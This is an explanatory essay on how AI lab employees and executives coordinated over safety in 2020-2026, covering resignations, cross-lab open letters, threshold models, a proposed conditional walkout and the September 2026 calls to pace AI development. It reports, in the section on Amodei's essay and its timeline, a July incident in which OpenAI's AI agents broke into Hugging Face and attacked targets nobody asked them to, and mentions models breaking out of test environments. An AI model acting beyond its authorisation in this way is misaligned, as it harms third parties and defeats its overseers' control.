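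Zoë Hitzig, an economist at OpenAI, made a more specific complaint when she resigned that month, as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She argued in The New York Times that people had confided their medical fears and religious beliefs to the chatbot, and that advertising based on this information could manipulate them in ways nobody yet knew how to prevent. She proposed other ways to pay for the service and independent oversight of user data. OpenAI went ahead with the advertisements.

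These cases are too few to support a rule, but they differ in ways that may matter. Leike described a shortage that others could confirm, and OpenAI was already under pressure at the time. Hitzig's complaint was just as clear, but acting on it would have cost OpenAI a new source of revenue.

### When the people who leave start a rival lab

At the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, resigned along with several senior colleagues, partly over differences about safety, and they founded Anthropic in 2021. Some of them had led the work on GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model. OpenAI still launched ChatGPT less than two years later, although so many scarce people should be very hard to replace at once. Those who left also kept building frontier models, so the field kept their skills and gained a competitor.

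Anthropic's defenders argue that a safety-minded lab at the frontier can start a race to the top, in which rivals copy its standards. In September 2023, Anthropic published a policy tying stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a comparable framework that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. This order fits the argument, but the British government had also been pressing labs to publish safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023. Anthropic was later the only one of the three labs to refuse the Pentagon's terms, and it would not have existed to do so if its founders had stayed at OpenAI.

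Critics argue that Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI doubting its caution, made every lab move faster by adding another well-funded competitor. Anthropic held back its own chatbot in 2022, but The Atlantic reported in 2023 that rumours about the chatbot helped to hurry OpenAI into releasing ChatGPT. Anthropic then needed customers and enormous amounts of capital, and Google alone is investing up to $40 billion in it, according to The Next Web. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards in place, partly because it saw little point in stopping alone while competitors continued.

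A new competitor also makes an assurance problem harder. In the payoff table for that problem, a lab should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is above one half. Suppose that each rival will hold back with probability 0.7, independently of the others, and that restraint is a mistake if even one rival races. A lab with one rival should hold back, but a lab with two should race, because the chance that both rivals hold back is only 0.49. If the new competitor were certain to hold back, the chance would stay at 0.7, as it was with one rival. It would rise only if the newcomer also made the existing labs more willing to hold back.

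On this evidence, Anthropic's founding probably improved testing standards and made it harder for labs to agree on how fast to develop AI. Standards can spread without an agreement because a lab can copy a rival's framework and keep competing. An agreement to slow down has to include every lab that could take the lead, and Anthropic's founding increased the number of such labs.

### Quitting or staying

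The forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges employees to resign at once. One commenter thinks that AI will probably kill everyone but still advises staying. The commenter argues that a replacement would be almost as good at making AI more capable but would care much less about the danger, and that a worried employee should stay ready for the day when many colleagues try to persuade their bosses to pause. Someone replied that the time for a pause had already come and that continuing the work was immoral.

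The case for staying depends on how much influence the employee has. In the worked example, resigning delays the lab by 1.3 days. Suppose that if she stayed, she might persuade her managers to postpone a dangerous release by 90 days, and that her successor would never try. If a day of delay is worth the same either way, staying is better when her chance of success is above about 1.4 per cent. Few people can tell whether their chance of changing a future decision is closer to 1 or 2 per cent, and an employee with unvested shares has a financial reason to choose the higher estimate, since it favours staying.

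Experience at Google should lower some of those estimates. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote that he had spent two months trying to prevent the Pentagon deal, and called the result "Shameful". Liguori told Breese that she too had "tried to stay and do activism and raise awareness". Both opposed a contract that the company's leaders wanted. The drone-swarm review is better evidence for staying, because the reviewers had a recognised role in the decision.

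Employees who stay can also lend the lab credibility. Liguori came to describe her work on electricity grids as "building the nice face of the devil". A respected safety researcher may similarly reassure regulators, recruits and rival labs that the company is careful, even if managers ignore her advice. If rivals hold back because she works there, but the lab is racing, the researcher is helping to mislead them. Resigning would correct this only if she explained why she left, since Rotblat's colleagues learned nothing from his resignation.

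Michael Davis's argument about complicity applies to people who regard the work itself as wrong, even if somebody else would do it in their place. But the argument is much weaker for someone whose job is to find the dangers, provided the lab acts on what she finds.

The fear of a worse successor is also a weak reason to stay because every worried employee can cite it. If they all stay, the lab keeps people it might have struggled to replace as a group. Each might be willing to stop work if enough others did, so they face an assurance problem of their own. Even if one lab's whole staff stopped together, a rival could take over the work, which is why employees of Google and OpenAI tried to act together in the 2026 letter "We Will Not Be Divided".

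## Joint letters and conditional pledges across rival labs

An employee who would stop work if enough others did has to find out how many others feel the same way. She can ask a few colleagues she trusts, but she may know nobody at a rival lab, and asking could get her into trouble. A public letter signed by employees of several labs shows everyone at once how many others share their view.

### Private worry and common knowledge

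Suppose 70 per cent of the researchers at each of two labs would support a slowdown if the other lab joined in, but everyone thinks that only 20 per cent at the other lab would. Nobody pushes for a slowdown, because it looks hopeless. An alarming test result might raise actual support to 75 per cent without changing anyone's estimate of support at the other lab. A statement with hundreds of signatures from both labs can show researchers at each lab that they have underestimated support at the other, even if it contains nothing new about AI. It can also make that support common knowledge, which means that everyone knows about it, everyone knows that everyone else knows, and so on.

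It also matters that everyone sees the same statement. If a researcher at Lab A learned the true figure from a private email, she would know what Lab B's staff thought, but they might still believe that Lab A's staff wanted to race, and so support racing themselves. After a public letter, she also knows that Lab B's staff have seen what Lab A's staff think. In an assurance problem, this shared knowledge can matter more than further evidence of danger.

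John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms".

### Granovetter's threshold model

In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed how a small difference between two groups can decide whether a protest spreads. In his threshold model, each person joins once a certain number of others have. Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with a threshold of 0 joins alone, which is enough for the person with a threshold of 1 to join. Those two bring in the person with a threshold of 2, and the process continues until all 100 have joined.

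If the person with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still join, but nobody would be willing to be second, so the protest would stop at one person. If *F*(*r*) is the number of people with a threshold of *r* or less, a protest of *r* people grows as long as *F*(*r*) is greater than *r*. The change lowers *F*(1) from 2 to 1. It raises the average threshold only from 49.5 to 49.51, but an outsider would see a lone eccentric instead of a mass movement.

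Silence at a lab is thus weak evidence that its staff are content. In the model, organisers can also restart a stalled protest by collecting signatures privately and publishing them together. In the altered group, they need to persuade only one of the two people with a threshold of 2 to sign before publication. The list then opens with two names, so the other person with that threshold signs, and everyone else follows. Anonymous signing may also lower people's thresholds, although readers will probably give less weight to names they can't see.

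The model gives every signer equal weight, but a chief scientist's signature may persuade more people than ten from junior engineers, and some employees may care mostly about how many people have signed at a rival lab.

### "We Will Not Be Divided"

In early 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon were renegotiating the terms on which the military could use Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic wanted to rule out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use", and was also negotiating with Google and OpenAI.

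On 26 February, employees of those two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their leaders to refuse the Pentagon's demands together. They argued that the Pentagon was playing on each company's fear that its rival would accept the terms. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," they wrote (quoted in Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*, 2026), which is almost a textbook description of an assurance problem.

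The organisers, who said they were unaffiliated with any AI company, verified signatures but let people stay anonymous. More than 160 people at Google and more than 40 at OpenAI had signed by the first evening. When the total passed 450, about half had given their names, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*. By the following Monday, the letter had 691 signatures from Google and 96 from OpenAI, according to The New American's *Tech Workers Push Back Against DOD Demands*, and the total eventually came close to a thousand. OpenAI had fewer than 10,000 employees, so about 1 per cent had signed by that Monday. The share at Google's parent, Alphabet, was about 0.35 per cent, but most of Alphabet's nearly 200,000 employees don't work on frontier AI.

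The companies split within a day. On 27 February, Sam Altman said that OpenAI shared Anthropic's red lines (Axios, *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*, 2026). Anthropic's talks with the Pentagon then collapsed, and OpenAI reached its own agreement hours later. The government cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", a designation it had previously applied only to foreign companies.

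OpenAI knew when it signed that Anthropic, its closest rival, had refused. In an assurance problem, that knowledge should have made it easier for OpenAI to refuse too. Anthropic's refusal instead left the Pentagon in need of a supplier, which made an agreement more valuable to whichever lab accepted. That is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, where a lab is still tempted to go ahead even if it knows that its rival will hold back.

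OpenAI gave a different explanation in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). It said it wanted to calm the dispute, had asked the government to offer every lab the same terms, and had protected the same red lines better than Anthropic's original contract did. If OpenAI believed this, it didn't think it had given in. The letter's signers had made it common knowledge that they opposed two uses of AI, but the companies had not agreed on which contract terms would prevent those uses.

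### What OpenAI agreed to, and what it changed

The contract allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models "for all lawful purposes". It barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or the department's own policy required human control. It also barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, as defined by existing surveillance law. These clauses mostly referred to rules that already bound the Pentagon, so critics could reasonably ask how much they added. OpenAI replied that the contract fixed those rules as they stood at the time, so a later change in policy would not loosen its limits.

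OpenAI also relied on technical limits. Its models would run only in the cloud, with its own safety systems and security-cleared staff involved. The company argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model running on the weapon itself, which the contract did not permit.

Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned the company's Pentagon contract. Some customers cancelled ChatGPT and moved to Claude, which reached first place in Apple's App Store, according to The Decoder's *After leaks and massive criticism, OpenAI adds safeguard clauses to Pentagon contract*. On 2 March OpenAI announced new wording that would bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by buying personal data from commercial sources. Intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement. Mills reported the next day that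 the two sides had agreed on the wording but not yet signed it.

The ban on using purchased data closed a gap, because the government can buy location records and similar information without a warrant. But the word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental, and the additions did not change the clause on weapons. The Intercept (2026) wrote that OpenAI's shifting explanations had only raised more questions about its willingness to do what the government wanted.

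It's hard to say how much the letter contributed to these changes. Only about a hundred of its signers worked at OpenAI, and the company was losing customers at the same time. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics there, also resigned, saying that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got".

Staff at rival labs kept cooperating after their demand failed. In March, Anthropic sued over the supply-chain designation. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI were on much worse terms. Dario Amodei called OpenAI's approach "safety theater", and Altman suggested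 that Anthropic was abandoning democratic norms. Researchers at rival labs can evidently trust each other even when their leaders don't, although the leaders still decide which contracts to sign.

Google signed its own Pentagon contract in April. By early May, companies including Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had agreed to similar terms, according to Fortune. Alex Turner, who had tried to stop the deal from inside DeepMind, left the company. He wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026) that Google's restrictions were even weaker than OpenAI's. Dean had also left by August, though Turner noted that no public information connected Dean's departure to the contract.

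### "Pacing the Frontier"

The signers of the July statement wanted the US government to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools that would make it possible "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask any lab to slow down now. They argued that AI may soon do much of AI research itself, that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control it, and that society may need a way to give itself more time.

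The letter had 1,134 signatories on 28 July, the day of publication, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. It had 1,224 the next day and 1,324 by 2 August, when Willison (2026) described the letter in *Open letters about AI development*. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces Andrew Trask's estimates of the share of each company's staff who had signed by the first evening.

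| Company | Signatures | Staff, according to LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These percentages are rough. LinkedIn's staff numbers come from users' profiles, so they can include people who have left and miss new hires. Trask counted signatures by searching the statement's web page for company names, which could pick up stray matches. The Google figure is the least reliable, because 10,219 is far too low for the whole company and Mowshowitz treats it as DeepMind's headcount. If some of the 199 work elsewhere in Google, DeepMind's share is below 1.9 per cent.

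A larger share of staff probably did sign at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic would need about 16,000 employees, nearly three times LinkedIn's figure, for its share to fall to 3.3 per cent. But about nine in ten people at Anthropic had not signed. Some may have disagreed, been busy or never received the invitation. Mowshowitz noticed that senior people signed at much higher rates than these averages, and that staff of Elon Musk's lab, xAI, were conspicuously absent.

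Schulman hoped that labs would start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, without waiting for the government. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws similarly called on the labs to immediately agree on a framework for pacing.

### When executives sign

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the July statement. Anthropic's chief executive signed it, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Altman did not sign, as The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn* noted, but he told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the text. Employees of either company who signed were therefore publicly agreeing with their leadership.

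Signing was riskier at Meta. On the day the statement appeared, Mark Zuckerberg published an article in The Wall Street Journal arguing for broad access to superintelligence. Semafor's *OpenAI, Anthropic back calls for US to pace tech development* quotes him expressing surprise that the debate was "so filled with doom". Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed anyway. Signing the same letter could therefore be dissent for one employee but not for another whose employer would be happy to see them sign.

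When a company endorses a letter, more employees sign it, but each signature is weaker evidence of what the signer believes. To take invented numbers, suppose a worried employee would sign an endorsed letter with probability 0.3, and an unworried colleague who wants to fit in would sign with probability 0.1. A signature then triples the odds that the signer is worried. If the company opposed the letter, the probabilities might be 0.05 and 0.001, and a signature would multiply the odds by 50. Behaviour at OpenAI fits this pattern. The February letter opposed a deal OpenAI had just made, and about 96 people there had signed it after several days. OpenAI endorsed the July statement, and 350 signed on the first day. The two letters concerned different subjects, so the company's attitude may explain only part of the difference.

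Executives' signatures have their own value because executives, unlike most employees, can decide to slow a lab down. Amodei would find it awkward to lobby against pacing tools after publicly asking for them. But an endorsement commits a company to little while the tools don't exist. OpenAI also signed a July letter, organised by Microsoft, defending open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Such models could make pacing harder, since no lab can recall them once they are public. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) described Altman as trying to be on both sides of the divide. Scott's more hostile *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* (2026) argued that the two letters pointed toward the same future.

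Rivals probably learned more from the chief scientists' signatures than from the corporate endorsements. Before July, a lab that considered proposing a joint slowdown might have feared that its rivals would see the idea as a trick or a sign of weakness. Afterwards, it knew that senior researchers at four large competitors had said publicly that the option was worth having. By September, chief executives were discussing a slowdown much more openly.

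### The price of broad agreement

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, welcomed the statement but thought it far too soft. He objected to its opening claim that a better future is "not guaranteed", when some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation at 2 to 20 per cent and others at more than 90 per cent. He argued that officials would immediately close a bridge if engineers disagreed in this way about its risk of collapse. He also thought the phrase "address emerging risks" was ambiguous. Readers could take it to mean fixing models that break out of their test environments, while signers could privately mean preventing AI from replacing humanity. He wanted the statement to ask for an option to stop before automated research runs out of control.

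Mowshowitz agreed that Soares's wording was better and that the signers should have been able to use it, but he thought "stop" would have lost many of them. He considered the ambiguity deliberate and right, because the statement was about as strong as it could be without losing important names. People could support preparing to slow down without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether it was time to slow down.

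The signers' own comments support him on this. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race". His colleague Micah Carroll thought the world might soon need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, did not know whether slowing down would ever be necessary but thought it negligent to have no plan. Another OpenAI employee signed but opposed any stop. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signers, as saying "they don't want a pause".

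Soares is right about what was lost in the compromise. After July it was common knowledge that many people at rival labs wanted the tools for pacing, but nobody had learned when any of them would want to use them. In an assurance problem, a lab needs to estimate the chance that its rival will hold back, and a signature from someone who might never support a slowdown hardly changes that estimate. A narrower letter naming a specific trigger, such as an AI system that can do most of a lab's research unaided, might have attracted 200 signatures and given rivals more information.

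Readers of Mowshowitz's post disagreed about whether such letters work. One argued that they succeed when employees put pressure on their own management, and that Washington would not give an international body control over a key military technology. Another, who sometimes talks to policymakers, said the letters are very useful because officials who can't judge the subject themselves need credible public signals before they act.

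### A conditional walkout

In November 2023, most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed Altman resigned. The threat was easy to believe because Microsoft's chief executive had guaranteed a job to anyone who wanted to leave. It worked, and Fortune (2023) credited the threat of a brain drain with ending the dispute.

*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from May 2026, proposes a conditional pledge across rival labs. Each researcher would promise to stop work on more capable models for at least *K* months if at least *N* employees at every frontier lab made the same promise. The post leaves *N* and *K* open. Participants could take holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work and do only safety research. Unlike the OpenAI employees who threatened to quit in 2023, they would not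 have a job offer from Microsoft to fall back on. The idea came partly from biologists who voluntarily stopped work towards mirror life, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe.

Because the pledge is conditional, nobody has to act first. In Granovetter's altered group, the protest stopped because nobody was willing to be second. If a pledge takes effect at 50 people, the 50 with the lowest thresholds can all sign, because none of them will have to act with fewer than 49 others. Once they act, the other 50 follow, even though nobody's threshold has changed.

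A small walkout would not slow a lab much. If each researcher accounts for 1 per cent of a lab's progress, ten who stopped work for three months would delay it by about nine days, even if nobody covered for them. A larger *N* would have more effect but be harder to reach. The author also hopes that a walkout would alarm governments and the public, which might happen even if the delay were short.

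The hardest condition to meet is that *N* people must sign at every lab. The author lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of reaching *N*, all seven would reach it only 21 per cent of the time. The real chances surely differ between labs. Few if any xAI employees signed the July statement, though signing would have been a far smaller sacrifice than a walkout. One commenter nevertheless thought a year-long pause would need xAI's staff, because labs the commenter distrusted were only two to five months behind the leaders.

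Researchers at the two Chinese labs would face closer government scrutiny and possible penalties beyond losing a job, and they would have few precedents for this kind of protest. If the five American and British labs each had an 80 per cent chance of reaching *N*, and the two Chinese labs each had a 10 per cent chance, the pledge would take effect about 0.3 per cent of the time with the Chinese labs included and 33 per cent without them. Leaving them out would make a walkout possible, but some Western researchers might then refuse to sign for fear of helping China catch up. The author asks readers whether a pledge without the Chinese labs would be worthwhile and leaves the question open.

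Organisers would also have to confirm that each signer works at a lab, or a prankster or a rival company could trigger a walkout with false names. But a message to a work address may alert the employer, and the author concedes that there is probably no risk-free way to check. The organisers of "We Will Not Be Divided" managed to verify people who stayed anonymous, but a leak of this list would expose plans to stop work, rather than opinions as theirs would have.

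The website would keep names secret until the pledge took effect and publish only a running total for each lab, under labels such as "Org A". Signers could still tell how close the pledge was to taking effect, because the walkout depends on the smallest total. They could also withdraw, and would have to if they changed jobs.

When the names came out, signers on work visas would have the most to lose. If *K* were three months, an H-1B holder fired at the start could reach the 60-day limit and have to leave the United States before the walkout ended. By one estimate, about two-thirds of top AI talent in the United States studied elsewhere, though many of them will have permanent residence or citizenship by now. A fund to pay legal costs and lost wages would help but couldn't replace a visa sponsor. After the trigger, only reputation would hold signers to their promise, and those with the most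 to lose might well back out.

The author expects some benefit even from failure, because a pledge that attracted few people would show that governments can't rely on the industry to restrain itself. But if the total were public and low, managers would see that they had little to fear, and each worried researcher would see that she was nearly alone. Organisers could avoid this by publishing no totals until the number of pledges at every lab had passed a minimum, say half of *N*.

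Nobody seems to have launched such a pledge. The author was asking for feedback and could not lead the project. The author wanted to start with a survey of lab employees, which would need ethical review and a partner institution. The DeepMind union's plan for research strikes comes closest, but it covers only one lab, so its rivals could keep working.

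## One resignation and the September 2026 calls to slow down

The biggest public move towards coordination in 2026 came four days after one researcher resigned, whereas a walkout pledge across seven labs would need many people to act together.

### Coxon's resignation and Hubinger's reply

On the evening of 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had left Anthropic. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict large amounts of text. Coxon's job was to make models more capable, though some outlets called him a safety researcher. He said he was leaving the AI industry.

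He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought the labs' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake, and that private companies should not be deciding alone whether to develop such systems. He also said that researchers who saw the dangers kept working because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, a situation that resembles an assurance problem or a prisoner's dilemma.

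Rival labs can't have learned much from this, since Coxon was giving his judgment of two companies, and staff at the rival labs had heard similar judgments from their own colleagues. But Coxon's audience was much larger. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) put it at 100 million people within two days. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software developer's blog post, the posts had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had received in 2024. View counts can include the same person several times, but few people in the industry or in Congress can have missed the story. A worry that lab employees had mostly discussed among themselves became common knowledge far outside the labs.

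Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as intended), replied the next day. He wrote that Coxon was right that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance of this at more than 10 per cent within a decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence".

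Hubinger is a better source than Coxon on the state of Anthropic's safety research, because he runs much of it and still had a job to lose. But rivals could not tell from his reply what Anthropic would do. A lab whose own experts are this worried might welcome a joint slowdown, or it might carry on anyway, as Anthropic had so far.

One reason to be careful with Coxon's account is that the resignation made him famous. His OpenAI shares are a weak reason for suspicion, because he accused OpenAI and Anthropic in the same sentence, and he had given up his unvested Anthropic shares. It matters more that he spent only four months at Anthropic, which is long enough to learn what colleagues fear but perhaps not what the leadership would do if its rivals slowed down.

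Coxon's motives matter less for some of his claims than for others. Hubinger confirmed that people inside the lab think the danger is real, so that claim no longer depends on Coxon's sincerity. Hubinger did not confirm that Anthropic was behaving irresponsibly. On that question, a former employee and a current one disagree, and each has some interest in justifying his decision to leave or stay.

### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

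On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei published a 3,800-word essay arguing that labs must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He had already said of the resignation, as quoted by paddo, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind over the previous few months. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. He thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the July break-in at Hugging Face, in which a large group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the whole internet. He added that similar but less severe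 incidents had occurred at other companies, including his own.

He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier lab gives embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with access like an employee's, the means to check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for anyone else.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this coordination is legally difficult, so governments would have to support it.
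3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei did not propose to stop training models. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers could now learn a great deal from the models they had, so he believed an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

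Three of Dario Amodei's competitors backed him within nine hours of his essay's publication, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The essay appeared at 10 a.m. New York time. An hour later Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns the lab formerly called xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Musk had kept out of earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Sam Altman agreed at 12.30 p.m., and at 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, called the direction correct but said the details needed work.

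In his endorsement, Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators with employee-like access. Musk and Hassabis promised nothing specific in the posts that Berkowitz quotes. Musk also had a business reason to be friendly to Anthropic, which is a major customer for his data centres.

Two days later Altman set out how he would slow the race. He proposed a safety case before training stronger models, outside examiners, and the same rules for all large companies, according to *אחרי סוף השבוע המטורף* ("After the crazy weekend"), an article for the Israeli site Ynet (Edelson, 2026). A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Requiring one before training would be stricter than requiring one before release, because a lab can lose control of a model, or have it stolen, before any customer uses it.

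### Cause or occasion

Coxon's resignation may have affected whether the essay and the events after it happened, or what form they took. It may also have affected only their timing, since much else had happened that summer that could have led to them anyway.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face |
| 28 July | More than 1,100 lab employees ask for the means to pace AI development |
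| August | OpenAI says it will slow development of its new model, Astra |
| Early September | Senator Bernie Sanders campaigns for a forced pause |
| 8 September | Coxon resigns |
| 9 September | Hubinger agrees with him about the danger |
| 11 September | Altman tells Fortune that OpenAI will not go public this year |
| 12 September | Amodei publishes his essay, and three rivals back its direction |

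The break-in is the event most likely to have shaped the essay's content. Amodei names it as a reason, and his first step addresses it directly, since evaluators inside OpenAI might have noticed the agents' behaviour sooner. METR's investigation of the incident appeared on 26 August, 17 days before the essay.

The idea of pacing and the phrase came from the July staff letter, which Amodei had signed. Fortune (2026) noted that the letter called for tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, which is close to what the essay proposes. Fortune also reported that the government had spent two months restricting AI models with few clear rules. Anthropic had suspended two of its models for several weeks to comply with export controls. These restrictions gave Anthropic good reason to want predictable regulation, whatever its staff thought.

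OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra also made people more worried about what the newest models could do. In August, the company said it would slow the model's development because of cybersecurity concerns, so it had publicly accepted before the release that a danger could justify a delay. In a reply to Amodei, quoted in a blog post by Reece (2026), Altman described pacing as "a primary topic of discussions we've had at OpenAI in recent weeks". Altman had a reason to avoid appearing to follow a competitor, but other evidence supports him. Huamani (2026) reports in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown* that OpenAI had published a long text in favour of national safety requirements a few days before the essay, and a company is unlikely to produce a text like that in a day or two.

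The effect of political pressure is harder to judge because the resignation partly caused that pressure. The midterm elections were less than two months away, data centres were unpopular, and Sanders had started campaigning for a pause before Coxon resigned. Afterwards, members of Congress begged the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, to keep the House in session to deal with AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety first may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. If Coxon alarmed voters, who alarmed Congress, which in turn alarmed the chief executives, then his resignation helped cause the calls to slow down even if none of the executives cared what he thought.

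The gap of only four days is also some evidence that the resignation prompted the essay, but it is weaker evidence if Amodei was likely to publish around then anyway. Some invented numbers illustrate this. Suppose that without the resignation he would have published on a random day between 1 September and the election on 3 November. The chance of his publishing in the four days after the resignation would then be 4 in 64, or about 6 per cent. Suppose also that if the resignation did prompt him, the chance was 60 per cent. Someone who had at first thought it only 10 per cent likely that the resignation prompted the essay should raise that to about 52 per cent. But if the mood in Congress meant that he would have published within the same two weeks anyway, the 6 per cent becomes 29 per cent, and the 10 per cent should rise to only about 19 per cent.

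Several kinds of record could settle the matter:

- **Drafts of the essay.** A draft from 7 September with the three steps in it would show that Coxon did not cause the proposals, though he might still have hastened their publication.
- **Messages between the executives.** If Amodei had arranged the endorsements in August, the nine hours of agreement were a planned announcement. If he first wrote to his rivals on 10 September, the resignation looks more important.
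- **Anthropic's first request to METR.** Giving outsiders laptops and badges takes preparation, so the date of the first request would show when the lab decided on its one firm commitment.
- **What managers heard from staff between 8 and 12 September.** A wave of threatened resignations would be a direct route from Coxon's act to Amodei's decision.

Earlier resignations offer a rough comparison. Leike was far more senior than Coxon and made a similar complaint about OpenAI in 2024, but no chief executive called for a slowdown within the week. Nor did any when Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic with a warning in February 2026. A resignation evidently isn't enough by itself to prompt such calls. By September 2026 there had also been a serious incident, a letter from more than a thousand employees and a delayed model, and an election was close.

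Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, wrote that the resignation brought the safety debate to public attention that week, but that the essay "isn't necessarily a direct response". Coxon probably affected when the essay came out and certainly affected how much attention it got. There is much less reason to think he changed what Amodei proposed. He may have had more influence on how quickly rivals agreed, because silence would have been awkward in a week when people were asking whether the labs were gambling with people's lives.

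### What the labs had done by December

A lab gives up very little by publicly agreeing to slow down. In an assurance problem, even a lab that intends to race wants its rivals to think it will hold back, so it also has reason to endorse a slowdown. Rivals should therefore give more weight to steps that would set back a lab that was bluffing.

| Step | What it requires of a lab |
|---|---|
| Four lab leaders endorse pacing, 12 September | Nothing |
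| White House accord, late September | Nothing binding, because the accord is voluntary |
| Senate bill | Nothing, because opponents blocked it |
| Anthropic starts work with embedded evaluators, autumn | Access for outsiders |
| Anthropic delays a training run, 30 November | At least six weeks of waiting |
| OpenAI proposes capability limits, 30 November | Nothing until labs agree on the limits |
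| Anthropic publishes figures on OpenAI's suggested measure, 4 December | Disclosure of some technical data |

The government mostly offered encouragement. According to Edelson, Donald Trump and China both dismissed the warnings at first. By the end of the month, the White House had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued its Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated industry-wide steps similar to his own evaluators. Congress did not pass a law. When Coxon testified in New York, he could describe the labs as he had known them, but he had no access to what they had done since he left.

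In mid-November, two months after the essay, it was still unclear what the labs had agreed to. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, wrote that "no one knows" what pacing means or how to carry it out. He pointed out that this uncertainty suits both sides, because opponents can accuse supporters of wanting things they don't want, and supporters can promise benefits that no real mechanism would deliver.

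Amodei's second essay, on 30 November, was more definite and outlined a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Pacing meant "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" unless safety and security had improved to match (quoted in Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Because this rule sets a condition rather than a fixed timetable, a lab that improved its safeguards quickly could keep going quickly.

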